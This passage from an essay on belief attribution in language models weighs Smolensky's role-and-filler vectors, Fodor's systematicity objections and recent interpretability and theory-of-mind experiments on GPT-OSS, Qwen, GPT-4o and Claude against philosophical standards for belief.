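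This threatens connectionism as a theory of the mind. It is much less of a threat to the claim that a particular network attributes beliefs, because a network that implemented a symbol system would meet the demand for recombination.

### Smolensky's role-and-filler vectors

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way for a vector to have parts. He described a structure as a set of roles, each with something that fills it. In "Anna thinks that Ben thinks that the cup is blue", Anna fills the role of outer believer and Ben that of inner believer. Let each person and each role have a short vector:

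Anna = (2, 1), Ben = (1, 3), outer = (1, 1), inner = (1, −1).

Adding Anna's vector to Ben's gives (3, 4) whoever is thinking about whom, so addition alone loses the structure. Smolensky instead multiplied each number in the filler by each number in its role. This operation, the tensor product, is written ⊗ and produces a small grid of numbers. Adding the grids gives the whole structure:

- Anna ⊗ outer has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1).
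- Ben ⊗ inner has the rows (1, −1) and (3, −3).
- Their sum has the rows (3, 1) and (4, −2).

If Ben is the outer believer, the sum has the rows (3, −1) and (4, 2), so the two thoughts now differ. A later step in the computation can recover the people. To find the outer believer, it multiplies each row by the numbers for "outer" and adds up the results:

(3 × 1 + 1 × 1, 4 × 1 − 2 × 1) = (4, 2).

This is twice Anna's vector. The same step with "inner" gives (2, 6), twice Ben's vector. A new person, Dina, needs only her own vector to take either role.

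Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that these are not real parts. The word "Anna" is on the page when someone writes the sentence, but Anna's numbers do not appear anywhere in the grid with the rows (3, 1) and (4, −2). A mathematician can recover them, but only the four numbers in the grid can affect what the network does next. They also objected that nothing in the scheme makes the two thoughts go together. Smolensky could design a network that represents "John loves the girl" if and only if it represents "the girl loves John", but he could just as easily pair the first thought with an unrelated one.

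Kenneth Aizawa and others later pointed out that this second objection also applies to symbol systems. A computer's grammar might allow "John loves the girl" but have no rule that lets "the girl" come first. A language of thought therefore explains systematicity only if its grammar is general, and something else, perhaps learning or evolution, has to explain why it is. The first objection is easier to test, because researchers can now change one supposed part of a network's activations and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

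### Role-and-filler structure in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues, a team from Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft Research that includes Smolensky, tried this on networks that nobody had designed to use such vectors. They assumed that a network's activations for an input are approximately

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role, and W and b stretch and shift the result. The researchers guessed in advance what the roles were, for example subject, verb and object, and let a program find the vectors that best matched the activations. They then threw away the network's own activations, put in the numbers from the formula, and checked whether the network still gave the right output.

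The formula can easily fail. In small networks trained to reverse a list of letters, it worked almost perfectly when a letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, but the outputs were mostly wrong when the position was counted only from the left.

Their most thorough test used GPT-OSS-20b, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a short piece of computer code returns, and three ways of rewriting a sentence, such as turning it into a question. They replaced the activations at every layer for all the words that varied between inputs. On each task, the model's accuracy fell by an average of at most 2.4 percentage points.

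The next experiment bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. The researchers gave the model "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" as a description of the object, and added its vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective this way worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

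So a part that is not written anywhere in the activations can still make a predictable difference of its own. A follower of Fodor could correctly reply that each edit changes every number in the vector, and that these numbers cause all the effects. But as with the swaps in the lookback study, the numbers alone do not explain the pattern in the answers.

McCoy and colleagues also ran a held-out test, but they withheld combinations from the formula, not from the network. For example, the formula was fitted without any list that had C in third place. If a network gave "C in third place" a vector unrelated to those for C and for third place, the formula could not predict it. With n unfamiliar pairs in a list, it could at best assign the n leftover letters to the n empty places at random, which is right with probability 1/n!, or 1 in 24 for four pairs. In nearly every network they tested, the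 formula did far better than this when several pairs were new. Arithmetic was the only GPT-OSS task on which it did not.

These results make it hard to argue that trained networks lack structured representations. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that some attention heads turn words into abstract variables, based on the relations between them, and that heads in later layers continue a pattern over those variables. The markers for "first drink" that Prakash and colleagues found also look rather like roles, because any character's drink can have one.

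But none of the tasks in McCoy and colleagues' study involved what anybody believes, and the method requires researchers to guess the roles. A network might also have well-organised vectors for the combinations in its training data and none for new ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest this as an explanation of why networks with structured representations still fail on new combinations like the hedgehog sentences. A formula that predicts what the vector for a new combination should be does not show that the network would produce it.

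The paper concludes that networks approximate symbol systems without quite implementing them, which falls between the two sides of the old dispute. One result supporting this is that a separate decoder, trained to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's activations at the full stop, got 71% of complicated sentences exactly right, but 96% when given the formula's cleaner version of the same activations. The activations seem to contain the role-and-filler structure along with a good deal of noise.

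### What Anna thinks that Ben thinks

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* also reports preliminary tests of nested belief. In one story, Ben thinks a cup is blue, while Anna knows it is red. The model has to say what colour Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is, and the right answer is "blue". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and usually gave the real colour. The version trained to follow instructions was right 94% of the time.

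The base models could do this when the prompt set out the two steps, Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. With that help, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored 99% and 100%. This fits the idea that the models have the component abilities but do not always combine them unprompted.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on one kind of story but only 57% to 65% on stories about an object that someone had moved, where it tended to choose by order of mention. Larger models, including GPT-4o, made no errors on either kind.

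Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stored the believed colour in the same place for nested beliefs as for simple ones. A subspace trained to control answers about what one person believes had 90% of its usual effect on answers about what Anna thinks Ben believes. A subspace trained on nested beliefs had its full effect on simple ones. If the model uses one place for both kinds of belief, any colour it can attribute to Ben can also occur in what Anna thinks Ben believes.

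Stories like the one about Anna and Ben have a weakness. Ben does think the cup is blue, so a model that ignored the words "Anna thinks" would also answer correctly. If the model did this, the shared slot would show only that it treated the two questions as one. In a better story, the cup could be red, Ben could believe it is blue, and he could have tricked Anna into thinking he believes it is green.

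The researchers used stories of deception with three colours to look for a router. Only one model, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B with worked examples in its prompt, handled them well enough. It had separate routers for simple and nested belief questions, and neither router affected the other kind of question.

Steele and colleagues found the same pattern for paintings of photographs and for paintings that someone has a belief about. In each case, combining two contexts created a new router over the same slot. They also found that the part of the activations that marks the context adds to the part that marks the object, so the model need not relearn the marker for "in the painting" for each object in it.

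The separate router could mean that the model learned each level of nesting as its own skill, in which case it would fail at any depth it had not been trained on. But the model might also build the nested router from its parts each time it reads a sentence. Smolensky's scheme would produce the same result, because when two roles have unrelated vectors, as "outer" and "inner" do in the example above, the same person in each role gives two unrelated grids. The finding that neither router does the other's job therefore fits both explanations.

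McCoy and colleagues' method could test whether the router is a combination of parts. Researchers would fit the formula to questions about what Anna thinks that Ben thinks and what Carol thinks that Dina wants, then use it to predict the activations for what Anna thinks that Dina wants. If the model gave the right answer with the predicted activations in place of its own, the router would be such a combination. It would be sensible to repeat the two results on nested belief first, since each comes from a single model and the two models differ.

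### Scores on higher-order questions

Researchers call a belief about the world first-order, a belief about such a belief second-order, and so on. Behavioural scores on higher-order questions vary from excellent to mediocre with the test. In 2024 Winnie Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 answered questions with up to six levels about as well as adults, and outperformed them at the sixth. But GPT-5.4, a much later model, made many errors on second-order questions about StorySim's hundred-event stories.

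One explanation is that a correct answer needs only one attribution, and a model may get that one right while getting others wrong. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking nine models to list everything the characters in a story believe. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model might correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet also list him as believing that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see her move it, so he has no reason to believe this.

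The benchmark has 895 short stories with 22,343 statements of fact and belief, about 25 for each story. The score, F₁, combines precision (the share of a model's statements that match the reference list) with recall (the share of the reference list that the model found):

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a model lists 20 statements for a story, and 14 of them match 14 of the 25 in the reference list, its precision is 0.70, its recall is 0.56 and its F₁ is 0.62. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average F₁ of 0.616. Models found plain facts more reliably than beliefs. Some answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but still said a character knew about an event that happened while she was away.

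There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists had an F₁ of only 72.9 against human annotators' lists for 21 stories. GPT-5 judged which statements matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama-3.3 as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking of models changed little. A model could also lose points for omitting a belief it would have stated if asked.

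Comparing accuracy across orders is more informative. The researchers gave these models and GPT-5 the reference statements and asked them to classify each one, for example by whether it is true and who shares the information. Accuracy averaged 72.2% across the models for first-order beliefs and 75.3% for higher orders. If nesting were the main difficulty, accuracy should have fallen with depth. The models scored low on who has access to which information, and some also scored low on whether the story states a belief or merely implies it. The higher-order statements may have been easier in other ways, since only about a tenth of the statements had an order above one and almost none were third-order.

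On this evidence, the models can usually put together the parts of an attribution but often assign a fact to the wrong person. Evans's constraint allows such errors, because someone who wrongly thinks that John is bald still has that thought. But a system that often attributed Alice's beliefs to Bob would be a poor example of a system whose states represent *Bob* as believing something.

### A small language for minds

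In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) ask what could let people recombine attributions without apparent limit. Cognitive scientists have built many mathematical models of how people reason about someone else's mind, such as that of a hungry student choosing between food trucks, but each model covers one situation. A typical model is a network of variables in which a belief and a desire cause an action. The number of variables is fixed, so the model can't be extended to a second student or to what the first thinks the second wants.

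They propose that a theory of mind is a small programming language, and that thinking about a particular situation is like writing a program in it. Their example is memo, which cognitive scientists already use to build such models. Its basic terms include "knows", "wants" and "thinks". A programmer can combine these for any number of people and levels of nesting, so a finite language can express an unlimited number of attributions.

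Fodor proposed one language for all thought, whereas Chandra and colleagues propose several, each specialised for one domain. The language for minds does not cover walls or the rules of noughts and crosses, so the content of a belief about a wall has to come from elsewhere in the mind. This is close to the demand that a system be able to attribute any content it can represent.

They also describe a simpler language that a three-year-old might have, which cannot express false beliefs. If development worked like this, a child who gained the missing construction should be able to use it for every person and content, without learning each case separately. But many children who pass the Sally-Anne test still fail the one with the die that is also an eraser.

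Chandra and colleagues argue mainly through worked examples. Their theory is about what the mind represents, regardless of how neurons or artificial networks implement it, and they regard studies of neural networks as complementary. Their language could help such studies form hypotheses about which roles to look for in a network's activations: who thinks, how they hold the content, and what the content is.

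### How much recombination is reasonable

People would fail the strictest version of the demand. In a 1998 study, Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall found that adults coped with questions about four levels of mental states but did much worse at five. In a 2023 study by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, 25 people learned the meanings of made-up words but interpreted new combinations of them correctly only about four times in five. Fodor and Pylyshyn could blame such lapses on limited memory and attention, much as they blamed limited resources for the fact that nobody utters infinitely many sentences. A defender of a language model could say the same when it loses track of a third character, and it isn't clear how anyone could accept this excuse for people but reject it for the model.

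The philosopher Elisabeth Camp's later work makes the demand less strict. In 2004 she rejected Evans's proviso, arguing that "Julius Caesar is a prime number" expresses a thought, however absurd, because people can draw conclusions from it. She later held that the ability to recombine comes in degrees, and that a creature can have a basic kind of concept if it recombines its representations over a limited range and can use them independently of what is in front of it. Her examples include baboons, which keep track of the rank and family of the other members of their troop. A baboon might be able to represent any animal at any rank without being able to think about much else. Camp suggested that a mental tree diagram could represent these ranks and families as well as sentences could.

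A system that attributes beliefs might only need to recombine them within a limited range, made up of the people it can keep track of and the things it can itself represent. Within that range, it would have to combine people and contents freely and use the result when the story is no longer available to it. It could still fail after three or four levels of beliefs about beliefs, as people do.

Camp's weaker version should still require that a system can change the attitude. Experiments on networks have varied the person and the content far more than the attitude (believing, wanting or pretending), and the nested stories used only "thinks" and "knows". Of the 28 parts in the count above, the three attitudes matter most here, because a system could combine any of its 20 contents with any of its 5 people and still only be recording which person goes with which colour. If researchers changed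 "believes" to "wants" in the activations of a system that attributes beliefs, the system should predict that the red cup will disappoint Anna, not surprise her.

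## Whether the system must itself accept what it attributes and use it widely

Suppose Ben paints a blue cup red to surprise Anna and hopes she still believes it is blue. He doesn't know that she watched him paint it. To follow this story, a system has to represent Ben's hope, which includes the content "Anna believes that the cup is blue". If asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is, the system should still answer "red".

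A system can contain an attribution without taking it to be correct. It might be supposing for the sake of argument that Anna believes the cup is blue, or it might have considered the idea and rejected it. A representationalist who requires the system to accept the attribution has to say what acceptance is.

### Fodor's belief box

Fodor answers with the belief box, an image for the role that makes a state a belief. A system accepts that Anna believes the cup is blue if a mental sentence with that meaning is in its belief box. If the same sentence were in its desire box, the system would want Anna to believe the cup is blue.

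In the original story, the sentence "Anna believes that the cup is blue" should be in the belief box on its own. In the story about Ben's surprise, it should be there only as part of "Ben hopes that Anna believes that the cup is blue".

An attribution in the belief box should combine with whatever the system wants. For example, a system that wants to spare Anna a shock will tend to warn her if it accepts that she believes the cup is blue, but not if it merely supposes that she does. The belief-box image leaves open how many such effects a sentence needs before it counts as being in the box.

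### Stich's linguist

Stephen Stich gave a partial answer in 1978 by describing what he called subdoxastic states, inner states that carry information and help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. For example, a native speaker's brain presumably stores rules of grammar that most speakers could not state.

Stich imagined a linguist who believes that if a certain rule is correct, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Her brain uses that rule whenever she hears a sentence, but she does not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because only her language processing has access to the stored rule. If she read in a journal that the rule was correct and believed it, she would draw the conclusion at once.

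A network might similarly have a state that supplies the word after "Anna thinks the cup is" and does nothing else. A system that accepts that Anna believes the cup is blue should expect her to choose a blue saucer if she wants one that matches, and to call the cup blue if she describes it to a friend. If the state has no effect on these predictions, Stich would have good reason to deny that the system believes anything about Anna.

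People don't always connect their beliefs either. Someone can know that a shop closes on Mondays, and that today is Monday, and still walk there. So it is fairer to require that the system be able to use an attribution in many inferences than to require that it draw them all. Some human tracking of other minds may fail even this requirement. If Apperly and Butterfill are right that adults have a fast system for tracking what others register, its outputs may be largely unavailable to deliberate reasoning.

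### Four standards for a model's beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe something like a belief box that researchers could look for in a language model. They ask whether the model internally tags sentences as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and uses the tags to decide what to output. They look inside the model because one standard way of measuring people's beliefs, paying them for accurate forecasts, does not work on a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it.

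They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it treats sentences consistently, so that it does not mark both a sentence and its negation as true, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
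- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to say.

Accuracy and coherence are each too weak a standard alone. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes solely for accuracy in telling true sentences from false ones. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Coherence is too weak because "most Westerners believe this" can be almost as consistent a property of sentences as "this is true".

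These standards concern a model's own beliefs about the world, but they carry over to its attributions:

| Standard | An attribution that passes | An attribution that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | In simple stories, the system takes Anna to believe what she does believe | It takes her to believe the cup is blue even when she watched Ben paint it |
| Coherence | It accepts "Anna believes the cup is blue" and rejects "Anna does not believe the cup is blue" | It accepts both sentences |
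| Uniformity | A probe trained on Anna's beliefs about colours also reads Ben's beliefs about locked doors | Each topic needs its own probe |
| Use | Changing "blue" to "green" in the state changes which saucer the system expects Anna to buy | Only the word after "Anna thinks the cup is" changes |

Attributions are easier to check for accuracy than beliefs about the world, because the researcher writes the story and decides what Anna believes. But other things, such as the colour she last saw, can still coincide with her belief.

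Coherence is more complicated. If P is the system's degree of confidence, then

P(Anna believes it is blue) + P(Anna does not believe it is blue) = 1,

but

P(Anna believes it is blue) + P(Anna believes it is not blue)

can be much less than 1, because Anna may have no opinion. Suppose Dina has never heard of the cup. The system should be confident that she does not believe it is blue, and equally confident that she does not believe it is not blue. A system that confused the two kinds of negation would credit Dina with an opinion about every cup in the world.

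Uniformity is the easiest of the four requirements to give up. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful to researchers. They also report weak evidence against it from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found cases where the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative wording. A system that represented its attributions about colours and doors in different places would be harder to study, but that is a poor reason to deny that it accepts them.

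The use requirement is closest to what Fodor and Stich wanted, but it is hard to test. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model choosing what to take out in the rain. If researchers pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it might recommend a newspaper instead. But what a model does with a belief also depends on its other aims, which researchers do not fully understand. A model with the aim of deceiving Ben would use the same belief attribution about Anna differently from one with the aim of helping him.

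### Apples, oranges and films

Another test of wide use is whether a system predicts actions and infers mental states from one consistent understanding of people. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's understanding is coherent, whether it carries over to a different kind of situation, and whether the model's predictions and inferences agree.

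Their first setting, ContainerWorld, is a room with a closed box next to a character and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character cannot see inside but has a belief, which may be false, about what each one holds. The character likes at least one of the two fruits and will open one container. The researchers asked GPT-4o which one the character would open in all 243 combinations of 9 pairs of beliefs, 3 sets of preferences and 9 pairs of actual contents, and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

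They compared these probabilities with six simple programs. The full program, HumanToM, uses the character's beliefs, desires and the cost of walking. The others leave out one or more of these, and the simplest uses only cost and always answers "box". The walk is worthwhile only if the character thinks the box has only the disliked fruit and the basket has some of the other. That holds for 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and preferences, so the simplest program is right about 85% of the time. GPT-4o still agreed best with HumanToM, and sometimes correctly predicted the walk.

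The second setting, MovieWorld, has the same structure. The character is at a foreign film festival, does not speak the language, and has beliefs about whether each of two films is action, romance or both. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, so the drawback is waiting instead of walking. GPT-4o's responses again fit HumanToM best, though less closely than before, and the next best fit was a program that ignored beliefs.

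Muchovej and colleagues then asked how well GPT-4o's answers about fruit predicted its answers to the matching questions about films. In some questions, it had to infer the character's beliefs or desires from an action:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Questions in each setting | Correlation between settings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 243 | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| The beliefs | 54 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
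| The desires | 162 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 18 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1. Only the correlation for beliefs was fairly high, and belief attribution is the ability in question here. But a system that infers beliefs reliably and desires unreliably will predict people's actions poorly, as the correlation for actions suggests.

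Some of the difference between GPT-4o's answers could reflect good judgment, because the two settings differ. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box of mixed fruit, but someone who dislikes romance cannot watch only the action half of an action romance, and might sensibly wait for the other film. Waiting 85 minutes longer is also a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps.

The third study compared the model's predictions with its own inferences in the same setting, so this problem does not arise. The first measure used Bayes' rule. For a mental state m, an action a and the other mental states n,

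P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m).

Suppose the character likes only apples and walks to the basket. There are nine possible pairs of beliefs about the containers, and the walk makes sense for two of them. If the model gives a 95% chance of walking for those two and 5% for the other seven, and all nine are equally likely beforehand, it should conclude that the character holds one of the two with probability

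(2 × 0.95) / (2 × 0.95 + 7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.84.

The researchers compared such figures with what GPT-4o said when they asked it directly. For the second, more lenient measure, they gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred from an action and checked whether it then predicted that action. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both measures in both settings.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated. Their result does not support a conclusion that strong, since two sets of answers can be related without agreeing perfectly. They also did not test people on these questions, and people might not be fully consistent either. Still, the model seriously failed to meet the demand that a system use its attributions widely. If GPT-4o had accepted that the character believes the box holds only oranges, it should have expected the character to take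 the walk that it had used as evidence for that belief.

In November 2024, the researchers tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They chose it as the most advanced widely available model at the time. They expected other models to do no better but left the question open, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models.

### Replacing France with China

Looking inside a model could show whether a single state feeds many answers. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of states that a model can report and reason with. It draws on the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, contrasts an image that comes to mind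 with the circuits that adjust one's posture unnoticed.

The researchers looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a given word, now or later. For each layer l they computed

J(l) = the average of ∂h(j, last) / ∂h(i, l),

which measures how a small change to the vector at position i after layer l affects the final vector at the same or a later position j. They averaged over one thousand texts, so that the result would reflect what the model is generally disposed to say. Combining J(l) with the network's final step, which turns a vector into words, gives one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary.

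They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 several sentences about France to complete, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". For every sentence, they made the same change, swapping the activations' components along the "France" and "China" directions and leaving everything else unchanged. The model then correctly gave China's capital, language and continent.

The researchers tried 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words across 16 kinds of question, and 76 produced the answer that fitted the new word. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present in these directions.

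The most interesting result for Stich's distinction came from a passage in Spanish. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in its language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The same pattern held across eight passages.

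The model therefore has information about the language in at least two forms. One is used in reports and many kinds of inference, much as Stich thought beliefs are. The other keeps the text in Spanish and seems closed off from the rest, like the linguist's stored rule. If attributions come in the same two forms, a model could continue a story about Anna correctly without being able to reason from what she believes.

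The experiments swapped "France" and "Spanish", not anyone's belief. The researchers also acknowledge that their method identifies active concepts without showing how the model binds them together, so finding "Anna", "blue" and "red" would not show who believes what. Swapping "blue" for "green" might change the cup's original colour in the model's understanding of the story, as well as Anna's belief. A test of attributions would have to change only the colour bound to Anna, then ask the model about the saucer, the phone call and the cup's real colour.

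### Chalmers's thought log

Even a method that showed how concepts combine would not show what attitude the system takes toward the resulting content. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, a system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers knew which, they would still have to find out whether the content was the system's goal, a prediction or a supposition.

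He proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes and their contents. His sample log, for a chess program, includes the goal of winning and a judgment, held with 80% confidence, that a certain move will win. For the story of the cup, a log might include:

- Judge (credence 0.95): The cup is red.
- Judge (credence 0.9): Anna believes that the cup is blue.
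- Suppose: Anna looks at the cup.
- Judge (credence 0.8): If Anna looks at the cup, she will be surprised.

For the story about Ben's surprise, the second line would become "Ben hopes that Anna believes that the cup is blue", which would make acceptance easy to see. An extended log could also link each judgment to its reasons, such as Anna's leaving before Ben started painting.

No current method can produce such a log. Probes usually need separate training for each proposition and mostly detect belief-like states. Researchers can also change the facts a model stores. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in one model, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower, so it could use the changed fact for only some purposes. A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences and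 sometimes includes the model's goals, but it can be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

Chalmers also replies to those who think a machine cannot accept anything because it has no mind. He proposes "generalized" attitudes, which a system can have without a mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. A log could record that a system treats an attribution as true and leave open whether it believes anything in the ordinary sense. But this makes acceptance a much weaker condition, which will not satisfy a representationalist who wants real belief.

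### When the model is telling someone else's story

A language model's log may also fail to show what the model itself accepts. If the model is continuing a story, the natural next words are those the story's narrator would write. "Blue" after "Anna thinks the cup is" might then reflect what the narrator takes Anna to believe without the model itself accepting that she believes it, just as an actor can say on stage that Desdemona is unfaithful without believing it.

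Wide use does not remove this worry, because a consistent narrator would also predict which saucer Anna buys. But to write as a narrator who follows the story correctly, the model usually has to work out from the events what Anna believes. It could then accept that, in the story, she believes the cup is blue. A child who passes the Sally-Anne test accepts no more than this about a doll.

There is some evidence that models distinguish what they say from what they accept. Anthropic's researchers made Claude begin an answer by making a false statement or by endorsing an obviously wrong choice for someone else, such as a campaigner against high living costs choosing to raise food prices. Claude nearly always corrected itself or stopped, and it argued for the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Endorsing a choice for someone else does attribute something to that person, but it attributes a preference,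 not a belief.

When the researchers made Claude endorse an option it had earlier rejected, it argued for that option in 88% of cases. But the word "BUT" was strongly present in the directions they were reading, which they interpret as an objection that Claude did not voice. They also found "fictional" and "disclaimer" there when Claude was playing a character, but not when it was answering as itself. Neither word ranked highly in the base model, before its training as an assistant. This matters because most of the experiments on the value slot and router used base models, for which the narrator worry is strongest.

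A story with an unreliable narrator would test the worry more directly. Suppose Ben tells the story, mentions in passing that he saw Anna's face at the glass door while he was painting, and later boasts, "She had no idea. She thought the cup was still". The model should continue with "blue", since Ben would say that. Asked afterwards what Anna really thought, it should answer "red". A model that gave both answers would have kept Ben's attribution separate from its own. A model that answered "blue" both times might have failed to infer that Anna saw him painting, so researchers would first have to check that it can work out what she saw when the story doesn't include the boast.
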